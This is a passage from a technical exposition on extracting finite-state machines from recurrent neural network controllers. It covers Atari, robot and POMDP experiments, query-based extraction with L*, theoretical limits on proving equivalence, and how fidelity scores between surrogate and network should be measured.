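This is the two-state machine from the introduction, but one of its rules has only partial support. The robot never met a crowd in state 4, when it had been approaching for a while, so the merged table takes the next state for that case from state 3. If the network drives on into the crowd instead, the surrogate is wrong there, and nothing in the table marks the entry as a guess. One record of a crowd leading from state 4 back to state 4 would have kept states 3 and 4 apart. When a large table has many blanks, several different smallest machines can fit the record.

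### Results on known machines and Atari games

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In one family of tasks, a hidden mode changes over time and the controller has to choose the action that matches it. Of the three variants, Amnesia requires only the current observation, Blind requires counting steps, and Tracker requires both. Their smallest correct machines have 4, 10 and 10 states, respectively. Koul and colleagues ran each variant four times with bottlenecks of different sizes, and eleven of the twelve runs recovered the correct machine exactly. The Tracker runs started with between 23 and 91 states and ended with 10, except for one that ended with 50, whose modified network was only 98% accurate.

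The same thing happened with the Tomita grammars, a standard test set of seven simple languages. For the fifth grammar, a network with a 16-unit bottleneck was 100% accurate and produced a machine with 4 states. With 8 units, accuracy fell to 96% and the minimised machine had 115 states. A large machine may therefore reflect small rounding errors rather than a complicated controller.

In the Atari games nobody knew the right answer. The ranges below cover four bottleneck sizes per game:

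| Game | Network's score | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

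Minimisation did not change any of the scores. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the bottlenecks, and they were much larger before fine-tuning, when Breakout scored between 25 and 85. Koul and colleagues traced the remaining loss to rare parts of the games. After clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The modified network never does, and the game times out. The eight-state machine for Breakout exactly describes this modified network, which scores about half as much as the original.

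The number of states is also a poor measure of how readable a machine is. Pong's three states stand for its three actions, but its ten observation symbols are harder to interpret because each stands for whatever set of screens the encoder gives the same code. The example robot's symbols had obvious meanings because its numbers were invented that way. Koul and colleagues did not try to fully interpret the symbols or states for any Atari game.

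### Keeping the decision points

Two of the researchers behind the method later criticised the minimisation step. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul, Fern and Khorram report that they found it very difficult to learn anything detailed from the minimal machines. Minimisation preserves the sequence of actions without regard to what the states mean. They show, for example, four frames from clearly different moments in Pong that all lead into the same state of the minimal machine.

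Their alternative starts from the full machine and simplifies only the drawing of it:

- A chain of states with no branches becomes a single arrow, labelled with its length.
- If the robot or player always goes round a loop a fixed number of times, the loop is drawn out as a chain, since no observation decides when to leave it.
- Several arrows between the same two states become one, labelled with the number of observations it stands for.
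- A person can mark the start and end of an episode where actions have no effect, and these stretches also shrink to an arrow.

The remaining states are the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. A Bowling machine with 630 states had only five.

In Pong, one decision point was left. The game reached it once per round, and it led to three different loops. To find out what the choice depended on, Danesh and colleagues compared screens that led to different loops and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference between their codes. The screens were almost identical, but the ball starts from a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each.

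They then checked whether such choices mattered with a procedure they call functional pruning. It removes one branch at a time, starting with the least visited, and sends the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score does not drop, the branch stays out. In all seven Atari games, this removed every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that does not depend on what is on the screen.

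For Pong, this seems to contradict Koul and colleagues' conclusion that the controller needs no memory, since the pruned machine needs only memory. Both can be true because the games in these experiments were deterministic. If every game unfolds in the same way, the screen shows how much time has passed, so a controller can rely on either the screen or its memory. The network's actions in recorded games don't show which it relies on.

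Functional pruning also produces a different controller. It shows which observations the task requires, but someone certifying the original network needs to know every observation it responds to, including those the task doesn't need.

The method worked better as an explanation on control tasks with random starting conditions. For the pole on a cart, the pruned machine had four states and two decision points. It pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until a combination of velocity and angle makes it push left again. For Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, the machine alternates between the two directions of torque, which builds up momentum. Pruning simplified the LunarLander machines only slightly, reducing one from 195 decision points to 184 and another from 249 to 230.

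The LunarLander results also suggest that the blank cells matter in practice. Minimizing the machines left scores unchanged in the deterministic games, but in LunarLander it lowered them from 180 to 165 points in one case and from 205 to 147 in the other. A likely reason is that random variation keeps producing combinations of state and observation missing from the record, and for these the minimal machine follows whatever the merger happened to put in the cell.

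When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, most of the extracted machines became unreadable, with large numbers of states that occurred in only one episode. The rounding may have been too crude, or the networks may really store a great many fixed routines and pick whichever fits best, in which case no small machine exists. This result is more relevant than the ones without added randomness to a robot working among other robots, because the other robots' movements vary from run to run.

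### Robots with Boolean networks

The task is easier if the controller has finitely many internal states from the start. A Boolean network has nodes that are either on or off, and each node's next value is a logical function of some of the others. Biologists use these networks to model gene regulation, and *Boolean network robotics* (Roli, Manfroni and colleagues, 2011) proposed them as robot controllers. They are not neural networks, since they have no weights and no real-valued hidden state. A network with three nodes has 8 states, and one with 20 has about a million. Because these states are already discrete, the engineer can skip the rounding and only has to find a short description.

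Garattoni, Roli and colleagues (2013), in *Boolean Network Robotics as an Intermediate Step*, extracted finite-state machines from Boolean networks that had been automatically designed for two simulated tasks. The first was driving down a corridor without collisions, which requires no memory, and the second was recognising a sequence of signals, which requires it. They ran the networks many times (200 runs with different starting conditions for the corridor), recorded every state, and drew a graph of the transitions. The networks used only a small part of their state space, and the graph centred on a few frequently visited states that corresponded to recognisable pieces of behaviour. These pieces became the states of the finite-state machine.

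The result is encouraging, but the researchers had to use their own judgment to decide which groups of states belonged together. Garattoni and colleagues suggest ideas for a fully automatic method, and Matteini, in a thesis from 2013–14, set out to develop a method for extracting such automata. The concentration on a few states may also depend on how the design process shapes Boolean networks, so we cannot infer from it how recurrent neural networks behave.

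### An underwater platform in strong currents

Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, applied quantized bottlenecks to a neural controller that needs memory. The controller has to keep a simulated underwater platform near a fixed point while waves push it around. The platform's thrusters can produce at most 2 newtons in each direction, and the waves peak at 2.6 to 3 newtons, so the platform cannot simply hold its position. It senses its position and velocity but not the wave force, so the controller has to infer the rhythm of the waves from what has happened so far and prepare for the next push.

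Thrust is continuous, so Lu and Liu added a third bottleneck for the actions. With three units, the penalty for drifting nearly doubled. Four units, which allow 81 different actions, were enough. Inserting the observation and action bottlenecks made performance 31% worse at first, and further reinforcement learning reduced the gap to about 10%. They also changed how the bottleneck for the hidden state learns. Its output returns as input at every step, so small errors can build up. The new training loss is

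L = ‖h − Q(h)‖ + 10 ‖h − Q(Q(h))‖,

where h is the hidden state and Q(h) is the bottleneck's copy of it. The second term penalises errors that remain after two passes, and it has ten times the weight of the first. With all three bottlenecks in place, the controller earned about 12% less reward than the original.

In 400 episodes of 200 steps, the platform went through 16,931 different hidden codes and 15,619 observation codes. A transition table with a cell for every pair of codes would have more than 260 million cells, and 80,000 steps can fill at most one in 3,000 of them. Minimisation reduced the hidden codes to 114 states (another passage of the paper gives 91) and the observations to 2,047, but Lu and Liu considered the result nearly impossible to interpret.

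People struggle to understand much smaller machines, even ones they wrote themselves. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a driving planner can start with fewer than five states. Once it handles all the awkward cases found in testing, it may consist of three interacting machines with more than 20 states each and be almost impossible to debug.

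To make the state machine readable, Lu and Liu kept only the six states that occurred in at least 17 of 20 test episodes. One was the starting state. In the other five, the controller applied full thrust in every axis, in different combinations of directions. In 14 of the 20 episodes, the platform settled into a cycle among these states, in time with the waves. The finding is plausible because engineers often use similar switching schemes when they design controllers for overloaded actuators by hand.

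It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from the selection. There are only eight ways to apply full thrust in three axes, and a platform in waves this strong will use them often, whatever else its controller does. A filter that keeps the states reached in nearly every episode will tend to pick those. The six-state diagram also omits everything the platform does between the key states, so it cannot control the platform, and a proof about it would not cover those intervals. Lu and Liu write that they still cannot fully understand the controller or analyse its stability.

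### Learning a controller from recorded behaviour

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract finite-state machines in order to check them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a task in which the controller sees only part of the situation. The researchers train a recurrent network on a finite, fully known POMDP, record more than a million steps of the network's behaviour, and build a finite-state controller that imitates this record, without looking at the network's hidden state.

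Each controller has a set of memory nodes N. In node n with observation z, it takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). This is a stochastic Mealy machine, and it needs fewer nodes than a Moore machine.

One way to find the nodes is Alergia, an algorithm from 1994. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree, where histories that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. Each point in the tree starts as a separate memory node. Alergia then uses a statistical test to find points after which the network behaved similarly, and merges them. Suppose that after one history the example robot's network chose to approach in 48 of 60 cases, and after another in 45 of 60. The difference could easily be chance, so the points merge if their later behaviour matches too. If the counts were 48 and 6, the points would stay separate.

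With unlimited data, Alergia finds the correct machine if the network is equivalent to a finite-state machine. With limited data, the test is biased toward merging. If each history occurred only four times, and the network approached three times after the first and once after the second, the test would find no significant difference and Alergia could merge the points. The extracted machine therefore tends to lose the separate states for rare situations first.

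The other method trains a second network whose memory is discrete by design. Hudák and colleagues call it a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network, or SIG. The engineer fixes the number of memory nodes in advance, say three, and at each step the SIG computes a score for each node. Choosing one node outright would give the training algorithm no gradient to follow. During training, the SIG therefore uses a blend of nodes,

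y = softmax((p + g) / τ),

where p is the list of scores, g is random noise, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The temperature τ controls how mixed the blend is. If p + g is (2, 1, 0), a temperature of 1 gives the shares 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a temperature of 0.2 gives 0.99, 0.01 and almost nothing. Training lowers the temperature gradually, so that by the end the memory is close to a single node.

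To extract the controller, the engineer feeds in every combination of node and observation and records the probabilities for the action and the next node. Unlike the table from a quantized bottleneck, this table has an entry for every combination, but the SIG extrapolates the entries for combinations that never occurred, and these may differ from what the original network would have done. The method also avoids the rapid growth in the number of codes, since three nodes give only three states, whereas three quantized units allow 27.

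### Combining the controller with a model of the world

A finite controller in a finite world can be in only finitely many situations, each consisting of a world state s and a memory node n. The probability of moving from one pair to the next is

T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a),

where z is what the controller observes in state s and T(s′ | s, a) is the world's own response to action a. The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the next situation depends only on the present one and chance. There are no decisions left in it, because the controller has made them all.

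Take the two-state machine for the example robot and a simple world with four states: the robot is in the outer zone (5 to 8 m from the target), in the inner zone (below 5 m), at the target, or in a collision. With invented probabilities, the chain looks like this:

| World state, memory | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| outer, search | wander | 80% outer, search; 20% inner, search |
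| inner, search | wander | 100% inner, approach |
| outer, approach | toward target | 100% inner, approach |
| inner, approach | toward target | 70% target; 10% collision; 20% outer, approach |

The outer zone appears twice because the robot behaves differently there depending on its memory. Let c be the probability that the robot eventually collides, starting from the last row. It collides immediately with probability 0.1, or drifts out with probability 0.2 and comes straight back, so c = 0.1 + 0.2c, which gives c = 0.125. Every other row eventually leads to the last one, so the robot collides in 12.5% of episodes wherever it starts. A model checker solves the same kind of equations for all pairs at once. The largest single model that Hudák and colleagues tested, a drone task with about 520,000 world states, has up to 1.56 million pairs with three memory nodes.

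The same calculation can't be done for the original network, because its hidden state can take infinitely many values, so Hudák and colleagues can only estimate its performance by simulation. The table shows five of their seven test models. Results are averages over ten runs, except for SAYNT, a solver that searches for controllers without a neural network and always gives the same result. Higher values are better in every row, and the last three rows show probabilities of reaching a goal.

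| Model | World states | Network (estimated) | Alergia | Alergia's nodes | SIG, 3 nodes | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 20 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | 6 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

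Three memory nodes are enough to come close to the network on all five. On the larger models, the extracted controllers also do much better than SAYNT's, so training a network first can be worthwhile even for someone who only wants the finite controller. Training took about 23 minutes and extraction took 2 to 8 minutes. The SIG's main practical advantage is its fixed size, because verification time grows with the number of nodes. In the worst case, verifying Alergia's controller took six times as long.

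A controller with only three nodes can still be too large for a person to read. The evade model has 158,000 different observations, and each node has its own rule for every one of them, so the controller can have as many as 474,000 entries. A model checker can process that many. The figures in the table also measure performance, not agreement with the network.

Extraction became harder when a single controller had to handle a family of 140 to 12,000 variants of the same task. Hudák and colleagues scored each controller by its worst variant. In one obstacle-avoidance family, the gap between network and extracted controller widened as the network improved. To find the cause, they gave the imitating network a continuous memory in place of the discrete nodes. Its performance then matched the original's, which showed that the limit on memory had caused the gap. A network that must work out which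 variant it is in while it acts may need more memory than a few nodes can hold.

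## Testing an extracted machine against its network

Every extraction method in the previous section leaves the engineer a choice that affects the number of states, so the states may reflect the method more than the network. The machine's actions may also differ from the network's after histories that nobody recorded.

### Kolen's objection

By the standard definition, two histories of observations lead to the same state if the robot would take the same actions after both, whatever it observes next. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) presents the Myhill–Nerode theorem for systems that accept or reject sequences. By this theorem, a finite-state machine can match such a system exactly if and only if the system's possible histories lead to finitely many states.

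Clustering groups hidden states that are close together, but nearby states may not lead to the same later behavior. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extraction can therefore produce illusory machines.

The first is sensitivity to initial conditions. One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at every step and drops the whole part, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2. Its output is A below one third, B in the middle third and C above two thirds. Starting points of 0.300 and 0.301 give the same first eight outputs (A, B, A, B, C, B, A, B), but the ninth is C from 0.300 and A from 0.301. Halving the initial gap delays the split by only about one step. A cluster of any width therefore contains starting points that lead to different outputs later, and the extracted machine looks random although the system is not. Kolen found the same effect in a recurrent network with three state units,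 which he started from a thousand hidden states within 0.01 of one point. After seven steps the states lay on both sides of the boundary between two outputs, and after fifty they had spread over the network's whole operating range.

The second reason is coarse measurement, which can affect what class of machine is needed to describe a system. Suppose an observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, writes *r* if the dot is right of a vertical line and *l* if it is left of it. Each turn produces a run of *r*'s and then a run of *l*'s, and the lengths of the runs differ by at most one. To recognise all such turns, from wheels of every speed, a machine has to count the *r*'s without any upper limit. No finite-state machine can do that, but a machine with a stack for memory can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels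 produce three runs of nearly equal length per turn, and a stack is no longer enough.

The wheel example is weaker than it looks as an argument against extraction, because the unlimited counting comes from pooling wheels of different speeds, whereas an engineer extracts a machine from one network. With two regions, a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different turns, which a finite machine can list. Jacobsson sees another possible flaw in that Kolen also samples a continuous motion at separate moments, while a recurrent network already works in steps. But he accepts that different ways of dividing a continuous space can produce different machines.

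### Networks that settle into stable states

Kolen noted that none of this matters if the engineer throws the network away after extraction. When the machine has to describe the network, Jacobsson adopts Blair and Pollack's 1997 reply, which is to ask how well the machine approximates the network. A machine can predict a robot's actions well even if the machine's states correspond to nothing inside the network. Such a machine is useful in situations where someone has checked its predictions, but there is little reason to expect it to predict well in others.

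Some networks do have discrete states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network that robustly models a regular language (one that a finite-state machine can recognise) must organise its hidden states to match the machine. The theorem covers only networks that already behave like finite machines, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular network does.

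van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched such states form. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to report whether it had received an odd or even number of ones, using all sequences of up to ten symbols. At first, the extracted machine was a tree that memorised the training data. When the training error reached zero, hidden states began to merge until the machine was finite, and from then on the network was right even on sequences of 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every later output. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this by the way training works. If two nearby hidden states require the same outputs, moving them together can be the fastest way to reduce the error. This happens only with enough data and small initial weights.

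Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, arrange sample sequences in a tree, as Alergia does. They merge two points in the tree if the network gives the same output at both and its hidden states there are nearly parallel (cosine similarity above 1 − κ), then minimise the resulting machine. With 300 sequences of ten symbols, this recovered the correct machine for the first six Tomita grammars every time and for the seventh in three runs out of five. On the seventh, the average accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 57% for ordinary clustering. Training the networks for longer after they had reached 100% accuracy reduced the number of sequences needed for extraction, probably because more hidden states had merged.

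The engineer again chooses the threshold κ. On the second grammar, κ = 0.5 merged so many hidden states that the machine accepted only the empty sequence, whereas κ = 0.01 left surplus states that minimisation removed. This suggests a check, similar to one by Blair and Pollack, of whether the minimised machine stays the same as the hidden states are divided more finely. If it does, its states probably reflect the network rather than the choice of κ. If the number of states keeps growing, the network may not correspond to any finite machine.

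The evidence for stable clusters comes mainly from tasks with two input symbols and an exact finite solution. A robot that reads distances in metres may have no such solution for its network to learn. Atari networks produced machines too large to read once the games contained randomness, and the same could happen with robots.

### Extraction by queries

Angluin's algorithm L* (1987) finds states by experiment, using two kinds of query. The answer to a membership query is the network's output after a given sequence of inputs, which an engineer can get by running the network. The answer to an equivalence query is whether a proposed machine gives the same outputs as the network after every possible sequence. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a sequence on which they differ.

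L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation it has tried. It treats histories with identical rows as the same state until it finds a continuation that produces different outputs for them.

Suppose the example robot's network makes it keep driving into a crowd once it has been approaching for two steps. L* starts with the empty history, after which the robot wanders, and tries each possible reading. Only "near" makes the robot approach, so L* adds a second state. It then tries each reading after "near". Every result matches one of the two existing states, so L* proposes the two-state machine from the introduction.

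The equivalence query returns the counterexample "near, near, crowded", after which the machine wanders but the network keeps approaching. L* adds "crowded" as a continuation:

| History | Action now | Action after one more "crowded" |
|---|---|---|
| none | wander | wander |
| near | toward target | wander |
| near, near | toward target | toward target |

The last two rows now differ, so the machine gets a third state, which represents a robot committed to its approach. When we built the machine from recorded runs, the cell where these rows differ was blank, and minimisation filled it with a guess.

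*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains the advantage of queries over a fixed set of examples. Finding the smallest machine that fits such a set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With both kinds of query, L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but equivalence queries about a neural network are generally intractable.

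### Searching for counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a program that answers the equivalence query approximately. The program builds a second model of the network by dividing its hidden states into regions, starting with one. It then explores this model and the L* machine in parallel, one input at a time, and records which region corresponds to which L* state.

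If the network's output after some sequence differs from the L* machine's, that sequence is a counterexample. The program also looks for a region of hidden states that matches two different L* states. L* always proposes the smallest machine that fits its table, so some continuation must lead to different outputs from those two states. The program runs the network on each history that reached the region, followed by this continuation. If the network's output on any of these sequences differs from the L* machine's, that sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region contains hidden states from which the same continuation leads to different outputs, and the program splits it.

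This largely answers Kolen's objection, because the program adds a state only when a concrete input sequence requires it. But the search stops when the two models agree, and both may be wrong. In one experiment, it accepted a two-state machine that matched its network poorly. Still, in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, the search ended with exactly the machine that had generated the network's training data.

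Extraction can reveal errors in networks that have passed their tests. One network had learned to recognise balanced brackets among letters and labelled all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Most counterexamples led L* to build a machine that handled brackets nested one level deeper, but one of the last was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. When Weiss and colleagues instead used random strings to answer the equivalence queries, they found only two counterexamples in 400 seconds. The resulting machine handled brackets nested two deep, compared with eight for the machine extracted with their own method.

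Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The search found that it also accepts "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @, and took less than four seconds to find each one. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found none of these errors. The extraction itself failed, though. After about three minutes, L* produced a machine with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

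L* reproduces a network's quirks along with its rules, so it produces a huge machine from a badly trained network. Dave (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, compared 3,600 machines from L* with 18,000 from clustering. The methods performed similarly on the Tomita grammars when the networks had learned them perfectly. On bracket languages, clustering was more accurate and more consistent. For two types of network, the accuracy of L*'s machines often varied by 16 to 22 percentage points between training runs, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. For a third type, accuracy varied by at most about 3 points with either method, so the choice of network may matter more than the extraction method.

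### When the network controls a robot

A string classifier reads symbols from a short list, whereas a robot reads numbers. If the symbol "near" covers every distance below 5 m, the network may react differently at 1 m and at 4.9 m. An engineer who answers every query about "near" by feeding in 3 m gets a machine that describes the network at 3 m but may not describe it at other "near" distances. This is Kolen's problem of coarse measurement, applied to the network's inputs.

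In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) use a type of machine that accepts very large or infinite sets of inputs, such as lists of real numbers. They learn it from recorded runs, without queries, and compare their method with an existing one on the Tomita grammars. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) describes a robot-learning method that turns observations into symbols and then applies an extended version of L*. The resulting machine supplies only a rough action, which a second network corrects, so a proof about the machine alone would not cover the controller's second network.

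Many sequences of readings are physically impossible. The target can't be 9 m away at one step and 2 m away at the next, but a membership query can still feed these readings to the network, and the machine may gain states for histories that never happen. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) marks such histories "don't care", so the learner can choose any action for them. It marks histories "don't know" if they can happen but the given controller specifies no action for them. The "don't care" mark keeps the machine small, but it is reliable only if the engineer's list of impossible histories is correct, and a faulty sensor can produce a jump from 9 m to 2 m.

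A counterexample for a robot needs a second check, usually in a simulator, to find out whether the robot can ever encounter that history of observations. The check has to include the robot's own influence on what it observes, since one wrong turn changes all the later readings. There is also no correct formal language to compare the network with, so a disagreement shows that the machine describes the network poorly, not that the network has made a mistake.

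### What is proved about exact equivalence

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) compares recurrent networks that assign a weight to every string, as language models do, with finite-state machines that also assign weights. Its strongest result is that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every such machine, whether the machine gives each string the same weight as the network does. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer, rational constants, and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

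The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). With unlimited precision, a ReLU network can simulate any program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. Marzouk and de la Higuera construct such a network with one unit that stays at 0 until the program stops. While that unit is 0, the network gives every string of n letters the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as does a certain single-state machine. The two are equivalent if and only if the program never stops, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also solve the halting problem. No algorithm can compute a distance between network and machine either, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

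The other main results concern easier versions of the question:

| Networks | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, any weights | Are all weights equal for strings up to a given length? | EXP-hard |
| any computable activation, weights form a probability distribution | Does the probability of any string differ by more than c? | decidable |
| the same | Does it differ by more than c for any string up to a given length? | NP-hard |

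EXP-hard problems need exponential time in the worst case. The decidable case has a simple algorithm. For c = 0.01, it lists strings and compares their probabilities until the list holds at least 99% of the total probability in both models. No remaining string can have a probability above 1% in either model, so none can differ by more than 1%. The measure is therefore weak for long episodes. After many steps each individual history is very improbable, and the models can differ completely on such histories without exceeding c.

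These theorems don't directly cover a typical robot controller, which chooses actions instead of weighting strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open what happens with other activation functions such as tanh. They also leave open whether an algorithm can decide if a network that accepts strings whose weight is above a cut-off matches an ordinary finite-state machine. This is close to the question Weiss and colleagues answer approximately.

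The undecidability proof also requires unlimited precision. On a real computer, a network with 64 hidden values of 32 bits each has at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ hidden states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle, but there are too many states to enumerate. The NP-hardness result holds even at finite precision.

An engineer may still be able to prove equivalence for a particular network, because undecidability only rules out a method that works for all networks. A claim of exact equivalence requires such a proof. A search that finds no counterexample proves equivalence only if it covers every possible case.

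### How much a clean test supports

Random tests can still put a limit on the disagreement rate ε. If each test has probability ε of revealing a disagreement, n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a disagreement, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 tests reveals a disagreement, that limit rises to about 0.16%. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the engineer needs about three million tests without a disagreement.

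The tests must be independent, but successive steps of an episode are not. Fifteen episodes of 200 steps contain 3,000 decisions but far fewer independent tests. One solution is to run 3,000 episodes and test one random step from each. The limit of 0.1% then applies to single decisions, so up to 20% of 200-step episodes could still contain a disagreement. Checking every step of all 3,000 episodes and finding no disagreement supports a stronger claim, that fewer than about 0.1% of episodes contain any. The engineer needs fresh tests after every change to the machine.

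The limit also holds only for the distribution the tests came from. Weiss and colleagues cite a network by Gorman and Sproat (2016) that made no errors on 2.2 million validation samples. By the 3/n rule, its error rate should have been below 0.00014%, or about a third of an error in 240,000 samples. It still made occasional errors on a separate test set of that size. The new samples may have differed from the old ones, or the validation set may have influenced the choice of network.

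For the example robot, suppose a neighbour comes within a metre in one decision out of 10,000. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 random decisions include no such encounter, so the machine could be wrong in every such encounter and still pass all the tests. The claim of 0.1% would still be true under the tested conditions. If the robot moves to a crowded site where one decision in ten is a close encounter, the disagreement rate could be 10%.

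## What fidelity scores measure

Fidelity is the share of decisions on which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[surrogate(s) = network(s)],

where the sum runs over the situations s in a set S, and the bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The formula leaves open where the situations in S come from. It counts all of them equally, and it compares single actions rather than what the robot ends up doing. A fidelity score has no definite meaning until someone has settled all three points.

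Continuous actions such as motor torques almost never match exactly, so researchers measure how far the extracted model's outputs are from the neural controller's. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the two.

A score also needs a baseline. In one of Qian and colleagues' experiments, a network playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it trivially. If the example robot's network wanders in 95% of its decisions, a surrogate that always wanders scores 95% without using any sensor.

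### Whose situations

Fidelity should be measured in the situations reached by whichever controller will run the robot, the network or the surrogate. The same tree can score differently in the two sets of situations. In the worked example of VIPER, the first tree tested only the distance to the target. It agreed with the network in all 100 situations that the network reached, but in only 80 of the 100 that the tree reached, because it kept driving the robot up to its neighbours.

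Both scores are correct. The 100% score supports claims about the network's ordinary behaviour, such as that it approaches any target within 5 m, but not claims about what it would do with a neighbour 60 cm away, because it never got that close to one. An auditor who wants to know about the effects of sensor faults or gusts of wind needs to test situations that neither policy reaches on its own.

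Data collected for training can differ from both sets. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues group the network's situations into clusters, so that regions the robot visits often count no more than those it rarely visits. They then add random noise to the cluster centres and record the network's action at each new point. This helps the surrogate handle the results of its own mistakes, but a score computed on such data would not measure how often the surrogate matches the network in any actual run. Farooq and Iqbal compute their 97.9% on 20,000 recorded decisions that they kept out of training. This guards against rewarding memorisation, but the score may not hold in situations unlike those recorded.

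### The policy that agrees more and earns nothing

Weighting the records can change which tree has the higher fidelity. Over all 200 records in the same VIPER example, the tree that tests only the distance to the target has a fidelity of 90%, and the tree that tests only the gap has 40%. If each record counts in proportion to its VIPER weight, the scores become 48% and 81%.

Bastani and colleagues take this further with a task for which they can calculate everything exactly. The agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of 19 cells, numbered from −9 to 9, and each episode lasts up to 30 steps. Moving down from cell −8 earns a reward of 30. Reaching cell 9 earns 30 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α set to 0.1, that reward is 29.9. Cell −9 gives nothing. The episode ends when the agent earns a reward, reaches either end of the corridor, or tries a move that is not available.

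The network moves left eight times, then down, and earns 30. One candidate surrogate always moves left, and the other always moves right:

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions before the episode ends | 10 | 10 |
| Decisions that match the network's | 9 | 1 |
| Fidelity in its own situations | 90% | 10% |
| Fidelity in the network's 9 situations | 89% | 0% |
| Reward | 0 | 29.9 |

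(Bastani and colleagues' proof gives disagreement rates of 1/30 and 29/30. To get these, one has to count the 20 idle steps after the end as agreements for the first policy and as disagreements for the second. Any consistent count puts the policies in the same order.)

The policy that always moves left makes one mistake, in cell −8, and loses the entire reward. The policy that always moves right makes nine mistakes. The first eight don't reduce the reward, because the network could still turn round and reach the larger reward in time. The ninth, the step from cell 8 into cell 9, reduces it by 0.1. The loss from each action is V(s) − Q(s, a). Adding up these losses over the actions each policy takes gives 30 for the policy that moves left and 0.1 for the one that moves right, which is exactly how much less each earns than the network.

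Switching from one policy's situations to the other's does not correct the fidelity ranking, which is the same in both rows of the table. VIPER's training weights don't correct it either. Every cell from −8 to 8 has a weight of 30, because the worst available move there forfeits everything, so the weighted mistakes add up to 30 for the policy that always moves left and 270 for the one that always moves right. Bastani and colleagues' theorem about this task concerns the loss from the action actually taken, which ranks the policies correctly.

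The policy that always moves right is the better replacement for the network, but "it always moves left" describes the network much better, even though that description omits the one decision that earns the reward.

### From single steps to motion

Small errors at each step can add up or cancel out, and an average over steps doesn't show which happened. Suppose a network drives the robot straight ahead across an open floor, 10 cm per step, for 200 steps. One surrogate turns half a degree left at every step. By the end it has turned 100 degrees and is about 16 m from where the network would have taken it. A second surrogate alternates between turning 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right, and it finishes less than a metre off. The second surrogate's mean squared error in turning angle is 25 square degrees, a hundred times that of the first.

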